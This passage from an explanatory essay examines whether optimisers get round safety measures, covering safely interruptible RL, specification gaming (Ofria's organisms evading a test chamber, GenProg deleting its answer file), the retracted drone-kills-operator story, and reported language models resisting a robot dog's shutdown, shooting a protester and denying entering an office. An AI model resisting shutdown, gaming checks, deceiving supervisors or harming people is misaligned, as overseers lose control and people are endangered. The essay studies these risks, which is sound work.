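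The result nevertheless counts against a strong reading of Omohundro. Orseau and Armstrong cite his argument that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown, and respond with an idealised learner that no computer could run. It comes to behave optimally on average in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They proved that, with two small modifications, this learner is also safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that allows occasional lapses. Great ability to learn therefore doesn't by itself produce resistance. Omohundro's robot resists because it includes the chance of shutdown when it calculates its expected wins. Giving a learner one objective and no constraint doesn't determine whether it will do the same, since Q-learning and Sarsa can have the same objective and only Sarsa takes interruptions into account.

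### What the algorithm solves for

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails. They distinguished the policy a program proposes from the one it executes after any override, and worked out which equation each algorithm satisfies once learning has settled. Overrides cancel out of Q-learning's equation. Evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search, maximise the reward the program actually receives, including the effects of overrides. Sarsa's response to overrides depends on the version. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the proposed next action, as Safe Sarsa does, and disregards overrides, while "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action and takes later overrides into account. Both versions are on-policy, so knowing that an algorithm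 is on-policy doesn't predict how a program will treat its off switch.

Langlois and Everitt reran a slightly altered off-switch gridworld with all four algorithms, and added a test of oversight. In this test, the program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either. If the program reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the program abort, and the program loses 3 points.

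| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Behaviour learned under oversight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Chooses simulation, exploits the flaw in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 |

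The averages follow from the test's rules, under which a program that chose reality and always did the task properly would earn 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same oversight behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The off-switch results were a little less consistent. Virtual Sarsa sometimes fluctuated between strategies during training, probably because its learning rate was fixed.

Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the supervisor's check while defeating its purpose, but needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other three algorithms. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite their low scores, because these two algorithms exploit the flaw where the supervisor can see it.

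The same indifference causes a failure in another of the 2017 gridworlds, where a flask of whisky gives the robot 5 points and then makes most of its moves random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it. Q-learning handles the random moves the same way it handles overrides, calculating the value of each action as if the robot's next move will be the one it chooses. To get both cases right, a designer has to decide in advance which disturbances the algorithm should learn from.

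Less is known about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They include A2C and most methods now used for reinforcement learning in language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a small problem in which the environment tends to execute the actions the policy makes least likely. It matched none of the other four algorithms and scored lower than all of them.

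### When shutdown ends the episode

Q-learning is unaffected by an interruption only if the interruption replaces the action the program chose. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a gridworld in which the episode ends unless the program disables its off switch within two time steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and being shut down earns nothing. An ordinary Q-learner disabled the switch. Shutdown here is a consequence of the program's own actions and scores lower than reaching the goal, so there is no forced move to leave out of the calculation. Cutting the power to a real machine mid-task may be more like this than like a forced step into a wall, depending on what the learning algorithm records.

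The 2017 absent-supervisor gridworld gives a similar result for a safety measure that relies on punishment. A short cut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the program loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only in those episodes. The program can see whether the supervisor is there. Leike and colleagues wanted it to take the long way round every time, but both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent. The choice of learning rule made no difference, since nothing overrides the program's moves and the short cut scores higher when the supervisor is absent.

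The program gets round this supervisor because it can see when the supervisor is away. If it couldn't tell, it would lose an average of 15 points by crossing the tile, and the short cut would raise its score only if it saved more than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues suggest something similar, a supervisor that makes random inspections, so that the program always has an incentive to behave as if the supervisor were present.

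Designers can also reduce the gain by changing what an interruption costs. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, describes a toy world in which people ask for water while a learning program has a task of its own, and a supervising program checks its actions. The learner can switch the supervisor off. In one version the supervisor responds to a harmful action by ending the learner's run, so that it earns nothing more. Let R be the reward for serving someone, r₀ the reward per step for the learner's own task, p the chance of a new request at each step and γ the discount factor. Switching the supervisor off then pays if

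R/r₀ < γ³p / (1 − γ + γp).

With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.82. When Balogh set R to 3 and r₀ to 6, a ratio of 0.5, the learner frequently switched the supervisor off in all five training runs. In another version, the supervisor corrected the mistake and let the run continue. The learner almost never switched the supervisor off in that version, but it also didn't learn to bring water, because the supervisor did that instead.

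### Overrides in later work

Engineers who override a learner's unsafe actions often want it to learn from being overridden. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of overriding unsafe actions in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. Replacing each unsafe action with a safe one worked best on average across five learning algorithms, and training improved further when a penalty was subtracted from the reward each time the safety check intervened. Such a penalty gives the learner an incentive to avoid triggering the check, which is useful if it can do so only by acting safely, but risky if it can also tamper with the check.

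Some robot-learning methods make avoiding human interventions the whole objective. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested one on a simulated lander, with a supervisor that pressed an emergency stop if the craft came down too fast near the ground. The craft learned to avoid the ground altogether. It landed when they also penalised the new policy for departing from an earlier one that already reflected some knowledge of the task.

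Interruptions can do harm even when the learner has no way to avoid them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of recent observations. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system had control, the memory filled with the results of manoeuvres that the policy hadn't chosen, and the drones were more likely to collide after getting control back. Three redesigned networks took information about the interruption as an extra input, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%. A policy could also use that information to avoid overrides, if its training rewarded that.

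Another approach changes the reward so that episode length stops mattering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained gridworld agents to be neutral about when shutdown comes while still collecting reward efficiently. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible episode lengths, and their agents scored close to the maximum. With two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent has no preference for staying on, but it still presses the button that delays shutdown half of the time.

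*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* relies on none of this. It recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot tamper with them even if its learning algorithm would otherwise have discovered how. In the off-switch gridworld, this would mean removing the button, and the best policy for A2C would then be to walk down the corridor and risk being halted. It would not stop the warehouse robot from staying indoors or the lander from staying in the air, since neither tampers with anything.

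## Limits and tests defeated in games and simulated evolution

The off-switch gridworld includes a button specifically to test whether a program will press it. Other researchers have found similar tricks by accident, in video games and in simulated evolution. Several of the best-known cases involve no safeguard, although people often cite such cases as evidence that optimisers defeat safeguards.

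### High scores with nothing to circumvent

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learning program that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the points for targets made circling the optimal policy.

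In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with a simple evolution strategy. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. One resulting network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and the game did not advance. Its score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000, according to Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search.

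A 2013 program called playfun learned which numbers in a games console's memory tend to rise as a person plays, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the last piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. Playfun tried out possible futures before choosing which buttons to press, so this example is closer to Omohundro's argument than the other game examples are. But the end of a Tetris game is a way of losing, and nobody designed it to restrain the player.

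The oldest of these cases comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved network that could output very large coordinates. When it moved extremely far away, opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Like a chess engine, this player could output only moves, yet it disabled its opponents' software. The case therefore bears on the reach condition, although an opponent is not a safety measure.

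### Ofria's digital organisms

The computer scientist Charles Ofria added a limit to simulated evolution, which got round it twice. His organisms were short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space in a computer. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so replication rate acts as the objective, although nobody assigns them a fitness score. They can raise this rate by performing certain computing tasks, which allow them to run their code faster.

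Ofria was studying how organisms come to tolerate high mutation rates, but improvements in replication rate interfered. He made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test chamber. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Lehman and colleagues report that replication rates stayed flat at first, as expected, but later began to rise.

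The test chamber gave every mutant the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The rule deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so mutants that didn't replicate at all passed. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they replicated as fast as they could.

This behaviour could plausibly have evolved without any planning. Suppose a mutation makes an organism halt on the chamber's particular inputs. The organism passes the test, and the trait does it little harm elsewhere because those inputs rarely come up. If one of its descendants then mutates to copy itself faster, it too halts in the chamber and survives, while equally fast mutants from families without the trait do not. Soon, only the families with the halting trait are getting faster.

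Ofria's first repair was to draw the chamber's inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half of the time has a 50% chance of passing, but the chamber tests each mutant only once, and a survivor keeps benefiting from faster replication. If, for example, the survivors multiply 10% faster per generation than their rivals and no further mutation sends their offspring back to the chamber, they more than make up for the loss of half the mutants after eight generations, since 0.5 × 1.1⁸ is about 1.07. The random inspections that Leike and colleagues suggested have the same weakness, since a behaviour may gain more reward between inspections than it loses when it is caught.

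Ofria's final design dropped the separate test. The system instead tracked replication rates down each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors, and this worked. Three of the four conditions were present both before and after the change: nothing in the objective favoured slow copying (omission), a fast mutant that escaped deletion left more descendants (gain), and mutation and selection supplied the trick (discovery). The change removed the fourth condition, reach, because there was no longer a test that an organism could recognise or pass by luck.

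*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) traces the episode to research that Ofria and his colleagues published in 2001. Muehlhauser takes the term "treacherous turn" from Bostrom, who worried that an AI might behave well in a test environment and reveal its real goals only once people could no longer stop it. Muehlhauser applies the term to any system that learns to detect monitoring, hides unwanted properties while it is monitored, and shows them afterwards. The organisms that halted on fixed inputs fit this description, but those that passed by chance don't, because they couldn't tell the test chamber from anywhere else. Unlike Bostrom's AI, which "realizes" that good behaviour will get it released, no organism in Ofria's system had any representation of a test or a tester.

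### GenProg

The other well-documented case is GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by evolution. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, credit it with showing that a machine could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. GenProg makes altered versions of a faulty program, runs each on a set of tests, and breeds new versions from those that pass the most. Its objective is the number of tests passed.

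One of its creators, Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, described several versions that passed a check without repairing anything.

| Check | What GenProg produced | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output in sorted order? | A sorting program that always returns an empty list | An empty list has nothing out of order |
| Does the output match a file of correct answers? | A program that deletes the file and outputs nothing | The comparison gave full marks when the file was missing |
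| Is the program using too much processor time? | A program that sleeps for ever | Sleeping uses almost no processor time |
| Did the test end in an error? | A program that always crashes | Two pieces of testing software read the error code differently |

The empty list is plain specification gaming, and adding more tests led to a better repair. The processor limit is closer to a safety measure. It existed to stop programs that were stuck in a loop, and a sleeping program defeats that purpose because it stays within the limit but never finishes. It is less certain here that the programs gained a higher score. Lehman and colleagues place the limit inside the fitness function, which suggests that exceeding it lowered a program's score, but neither they nor Weimer give the sleeping programs' scores. A program that sleeps for ever would still fail any test that required output.

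The deleted answer file is the most striking of the four cases, but it is weaker evidence of selection than it first appears. Programs scored higher the closer their output came to the answers in the file. One candidate deleted the file, and from then on every candidate got a perfect score. The deletion therefore gave that candidate no advantage over the others, so selection did not favour it. A single random variant was enough because GenProg ran its candidates with permission to delete the files used to judge them, and denying that permission would have prevented the deletion.

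Other candidates did damage that did not raise any candidate's score. Some killed the command shell that had launched them. Some used so much memory that the operating system began killing other programs, including GenProg. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which hosted them, warned of suspected spam. A candidate that stops GenProg also ends the search that might have copied it. These were accidents of random variation, and they would have been just as likely if GenProg had chosen survivors at random.

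Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding particular behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs in all three cases they describe (the sorting program, the answer file and the processor limit). Weimer also recommended asking, before using any test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. These checks take little effort and can reveal ways to pass the test without doing the task. Ofria's first test chamber would have failed the first check, since an organism that did nothing passed.

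### Selection without foresight

Selection alone was enough for Ofria's organisms and GenProg's candidates to defeat the tests. None of them represented a supervisor, predicted what it would do, or compared plans. Ofria's chamber changed which organisms left descendants, so the population adapted to it as it would to any other part of its environment. If he had only recorded the measurements and deleted nothing, selection would not have favoured organisms that defeated them. Evolution strategies disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's gridworld for the same reason.

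A failed attempt also does less damage to an evolutionary search than to the coffee robot, which loses everything if it tries to disable the switch and fails. When one of 798 altered networks does something ruinous, the search loses that candidate and continues with the others. A risk that would deter a single planning robot may therefore hardly slow an evolutionary search.

Because the search has no foresight, it needs many attempts. It can get round a measure that deletes one mutant at a time, since each deletion leaves thousands of others that may behave differently. It could not adapt to a measure that shut down the whole experiment at the first violation, whereas Omohundro's robot could in principle anticipate such a measure and defeat it on the first try.

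### A filter tested in three games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) deliberately tested a safety measure in three Atari games. The learning program had to avoid one outcome in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and letting the bird die on the first level of Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any action about to cause the forbidden outcome. A neural network learned to imitate that person's decisions and then took over as a filter. The program also lost reward for each blocked action.

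The filter prevented every forbidden outcome in Pong and Space Invaders, while programs without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Space Invaders, it may have held only because the programs had little to gain by getting past it, since blocking the shots did not hurt performance. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues also tried the filter on a program that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it still blocked every attempt. That program had learned to seek out the zone but had no action that would get it there.

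In Road Runner, the filter cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but didn't eliminate them. Programs can score well in this game by dying near the end of the first level and replaying it. Late in training, the program found situations in the top right corner of the screen that the filter misjudged, and died there. These deaths went unpenalised because the penalty applied only to actions the filter caught. Saunders and colleagues corrected mistaken labels in the filter's training data and retrained the filter.

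They also tried the penalty alone, without blocking anything. In Pong and Road Runner they set it higher than any reward the program could get in an episode, so causing the forbidden outcome could never increase its total reward. The programs still caused it at a low rate. In Pong this happened because the network periodically lost what it had learned about how bad the outcome was and had to cause it again to relearn. Behaviour that defeats a safety measure's purpose can therefore persist even when it brings no gain, because learning is imperfect.

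### How researchers chose the stories

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they called a "greatest hits" collection. Many describe searches that found unexpectedly good solutions or reproduced something known from biology. Only a few involve a limit or a check, such as the one in which a robot arm gripped a box even though its gripper was disabled. Nobody counted the experiments in which a limit held, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often limits fail.

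The Q*bert anecdote leaves out much of the original results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks under the settings that produced the famous score. The one that found the bug averaged only about 263,000 points over 30 games, because it scored poorly in 22 of them. The other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, both below the earlier record. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most training runs settled on diving to the seabed and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. The search didn't find the behaviour that would have earned more points.

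The evidence on GenProg goes beyond anecdotes. Its creators had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. Errors in the software that ran the tests had let most of the patches pass without producing correct outputs. When Qi and colleagues corrected those errors and strengthened the tests, GenProg patched only 2 of the 105 bugs, both correctly. This supports the anecdotes, since weak checks let through many bad patches. But GenProg did not find cleverer ways round the stronger checks, and for nearly all of the bugs it found no patch that passed.

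People seldom report a system's failure to find a trick, so collections of anecdotes can overstate how common tricks are. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce such behaviour on purpose, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get language models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. Collections can also understate how common tricks are, because they include only those that somebody noticed. Ofria found the trick in his experiment because replication rates rose when they should have been flat. He might never have known if the organisms had defeated a check on something he wasn't plotting.

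Some of the accounts were also published late or contradict each other. Ofria's story appeared nearly twenty years after the work, and it omits how many populations evolved the trick and how long they took. Another Q*bert network repeatedly jumped to its death to lure an enemy after it. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, killing the enemy earned enough points to win back the lost life, whereas Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to a bug that stopped the game from counting the death. These gaps and discrepancies cast little doubt on whether the events happened, but they make it hard to estimate how easily the events would happen again.

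Most of the measures were research devices. Ofria's chamber held a variable steady, GenProg's processor limit saved computing time, and the Road Runner filter protected a video game character. They were still real limits and checks, and optimisers got past them without help from a planner. But the people who wrote GenProg's tests, for example, had human programmers in mind, and a human programmer asked to fix a sorting routine would not submit one that returns nothing. An engineer who expects the system to exploit every gap would build a different test, and these cases provide little evidence about how often that test would fail.

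## Robots: disabled parts, a drone story and a shutdown button

A robot's limits are often physical, such as a locked joint or a switch that cuts the power, and a robot that gets round them can hurt people. Omohundro's argument was about a robot, and people often support it with stories about robots. Most of these stories involve no safety measure, and one of the most widely shared describes an experiment that never took place.

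### Disabled motors and grippers

In 1996 the computer scientists Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to guide a simulated robot arm to a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. Lehman and colleagues report that the cause was a bug that had completely disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round by inertia. It repeated this movement until it arrived.

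Nobody had deliberately switched the motor off, so the arm had no safety measure to get round. The case shows only that a search can find a substitute for a missing part, though the search may take longer.

Ecarlat and colleagues deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper. They first used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour instead of a single winner, to collect movements that would put a small box in as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. They then prevented the gripper from opening and closing. The search still found a way to grip the box, though one would expect the arm only to push it about clumsily. In a fast sweep across the table, the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and ended up held between them. The arm could then carry it to a wide range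 of positions.

All four conditions hold here. The search gave no value to keeping the gripper shut, and holding the box made more positions available. Ecarlat and colleagues had taken away the arm's control of its fingers without fixing them in place, so the fingers could still move if something pushed them, and the search found a way to push them. The restriction was part of an experiment and protected nobody, but it is relevant to safety because factories lock parts of machines to protect workers.

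Engineers often want a robot to get round a broken part, but an evolutionary search cannot distinguish a broken part from one that someone disabled for safety. The flexibility that keeps a damaged robot walking could therefore also help it get round a deliberate restriction. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for broken legs and motors. In simulation, they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. A damaged robot could then try gaits from this collection and, in under two minutes, find one that still worked. The team thought that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

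### Safety checks that produce the score

A plane landing on an aircraft carrier hooks a cable, and a braking system slows the plane by pressing on two drums attached to the cable. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software that would adjust the pressure to stop a simulated plane quickly but safely. Programs scored better when they put less mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

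These solutions produced a force too large for the simulator to store. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to zero, like a car's mileage counter rolling over. In the same way, Feldt's simulator sometimes recorded an enormous braking force as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that could have torn a real aircraft apart.

In Feldt's case, the stress calculation was both the safety check and the source of the score, as with the toxicity screen that Osei mentions. There was no separate safeguard, so by gaming the score the software also got round the check. But the trick depended on an arithmetic error and would not have worked outside the simulator, whereas forcing a gripper open relies on ordinary mechanics. The danger was that engineers might approve a bad design, not that a machine would disable its safeguards while running.

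OpenAI and DeepMind tried using human judgement to produce the score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a program that starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The program builds a model of the reward that best explains these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to score well on that model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

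Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it had a grip. OpenAI says this policy tricks the evaluators, but training can produce such a policy without any intention to deceive. If a clip looks like a grasp, the evaluator picks it, the reward model gives that behaviour a higher score, and the robot does it more often. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

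The hand in front of the camera is closer to circumventing a supervisor than the aircraft brake is. OpenAI used human judges partly for safety, because a slightly wrong hand-written goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. But the judges' only role was to supply the score, not to stop the robot from doing something harmful that would otherwise have scored well.

### The drone that attacked its operator

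Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, published on the Royal Aeronautical Society's website, covers the society's conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. One of the speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to the passage about his talk, quoted in Willison (2023), an AI-enabled drone in a simulated test had the task of finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone's training had reinforced destroying the sites, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals prevented it from doing this.

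Hamilton then described an attempted fix, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. He said the trainers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and that it then started destroying the communication tower the operator used to stop it from attacking.

None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that on 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone 'Attacked' Operator* reports that the Air Force said people had taken his remarks out of context. But listeners had good reason to think the test was real, since Hamilton had told them "We were training it in simulation", according to DefenseScoop's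 *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...*. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the Society's full correction, which adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it is the same kind of argument as Russell's coffee robot, and we can check it with made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60. It can destroy all ten by killing the operator, destroying the tower or flying out of radio range, but the time this takes lowers its score by 5, 10 or 15 points respectively. The trainers first add a 60-point penalty for killing the operator, and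 later the same penalty for destroying the tower.

| Behaviour | No penalties | Penalty for killing the operator | Penalties for both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator | 95 | 35 | 35 |
| Destroy the tower | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Fly out of radio range | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Each penalty lowers the drone's best available score only to that of the next-best method, from 95 to 90 and then to 85. Obedience scores 60, so after two penalties disobedience still scores 25 points more. Adding prohibitions one at a time mostly changes which method scores best. The operator's veto is secure only when the prohibitions cover every available method that scores more than 60.

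The story also assumes that the drone can fire without a signal from its operator. If its weapons needed a new approval signal for each site, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it with no approvals and no further points, so the trainers would not need a penalty for either attack. The drone could still gain by getting approvals it shouldn't have, for example by reporting that no civilians were near a site when some were.

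A drone would also be unlikely to discover these attacks by trial and error. Its simulator would have to contain an operator and a tower that missiles could destroy, and the refusals would have to stop once either was gone. Someone writing a simulator for attacks on missile sites would have little reason to include any of this. A system that could plan and already knew about radios and chains of command might work out the attacks without practice.

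Researchers have patched loopholes one at a time in real projects, with mixed results. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. Krcah patched this by scoring them instead on how high the block that started lowest rose. Some then evolved into long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. This raised their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

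In other projects, the patches worked. Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers and jumpers that exploited errors in the physics, and after he fixed the errors, they evolved many realistic ways of moving. During the development of the video game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up and over the walls that players place as obstacles. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots then walked round the walls. These researchers could see each failure, fix it and start again with little harm done. On a real mission, people would learn that a penalty was missing only after the operator had died.

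### The robot dog

In February 2026 a *Technical Report* from Palisade Research, which studies the strategic abilities and motivations of AI agents, described a language model that interfered with the shutdown of a real robot dog it controlled. The model, whose task was to patrol a room, could see through the robot's camera and issue movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down on its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the software responsible for it.

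This is much better evidence of circumvention than the gripper, the brake or the drone, because the button's only purpose was to stop the robot and the model made it ineffective. The trials on the physical robot show that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but ten trials are too few to measure its rate. They also don't show that the model was more compliant when it controlled a physical robot, because if the true rate there were also 52%, three or fewer cases in ten trials would occur about one time in seven.

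Palisade Research reports that when the researchers explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown, it resisted in only 2 of 100 simulated trials. This is directly relevant to the omission condition, because an instruction that gave the button priority removed about 96% of the interference. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen language models without a robot, also found that the clarity of such an instruction affects how often the models resist.

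*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues, from a similar test without a robot, that models resist shutdown because they are instructed both to finish a task and to allow shutdown, and it isn't clear to them which instruction takes priority. The fall from 52 to 2 fits this kind of explanation better than a strong preference for staying on. A failure rate of 2% is still high for an off switch. If the simulated trials were representative, someone who pressed the button once a day could expect it to fail about once every seven weeks.

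The instruction also differs from the penalties in Hamilton's story. If the model understands and follows it, "allow shutdown" rules out every way of preventing shutdown, including ways the person giving the instruction hasn't thought of. A penalty in a reward function applies only to events that a program can detect, so to get the same coverage, the drone's trainers would have needed a detector for any loss of the operator's control.

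### What the language model added

Earlier robots could have patrolled a room with a button in it, but their software would not have identified what the button was for. The evolved controllers for Moriarty and Miikkulainen's arm could output only movements, and evolution needed many attempts to find a useful one. The robot dog's language model could read a label, connect a person's action with the end of its patrol, and change software, so it could find a way to prevent the shutdown within a single trial. The model's general knowledge helped meet the discovery condition, and its access to the robot's software met the reach condition.

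In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of robots including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. The models' controls ranged from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. A model that understands off switches will presumably understand them whichever robot it controls, but whether it can get round one depends on what its controls let it do.

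A language model is also a less pure example of a single-objective optimiser than an evolved arm, because it is trained for far more than the task at hand. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) had models control a simulated delivery robot. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

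The protester was an obstacle, not a safety measure, but the case resembles Omohundro's chess robot, whose objective includes nothing that counts against murder. All the models had the same delivery to make, so the task alone can't explain why only some of them shot people. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Shooting him didn't obviously help the delivery, so we can't assume that a robot's violence is always a means to its assigned goal.

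Some failures also come from misunderstanding. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to bring out failures, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But the results suggest that a model in a shutdown test may leave the off switch alone because it hasn't noticed anyone pressing it. It could then resist shutdown more often as its perception improves, even if nothing else about it changes.

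Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that in 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. A supervisor who relied on the robot's account would have missed those entries. A model may therefore be able to weaken supervision without changing any software.

Engineers can make a shutdown button harder to defeat by building it so that the model can't alter it. Palisade's button worked through software that the model could change, and pressing it didn't stop the robot until the next action. A switch wired between the battery and the motors would cut the power immediately, whatever the model did to the software. This would follow the Singapore Consensus's advice to put shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop. But the model would still control the robot's legs, so it could make the robot stand in front of the switch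 or walk away from anyone trying to reach it.

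## Whether narrow systems can act on the incentive

Chess engines have the same objective as Omohundro's chess robot and have outplayed humans for decades, yet none has ever tried to stop anyone from switching it off. Critics conclude that the argument fails for Omohundro's own example. A defender can reply that an engine has the incentive but no means to act on it. To choose between these views, we need to identify what the engine lacks and whether other narrow systems lack it too.

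### The search-space objection

The 2018 post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, first argues that a chess program has no goals. People decide which moves the program may consider and how it searches them, so the post attributes the goal of winning to those people. According to the post, the same is true of neural networks and evolutionary methods, which are only different ways of finding good strategies within a space that people have defined.

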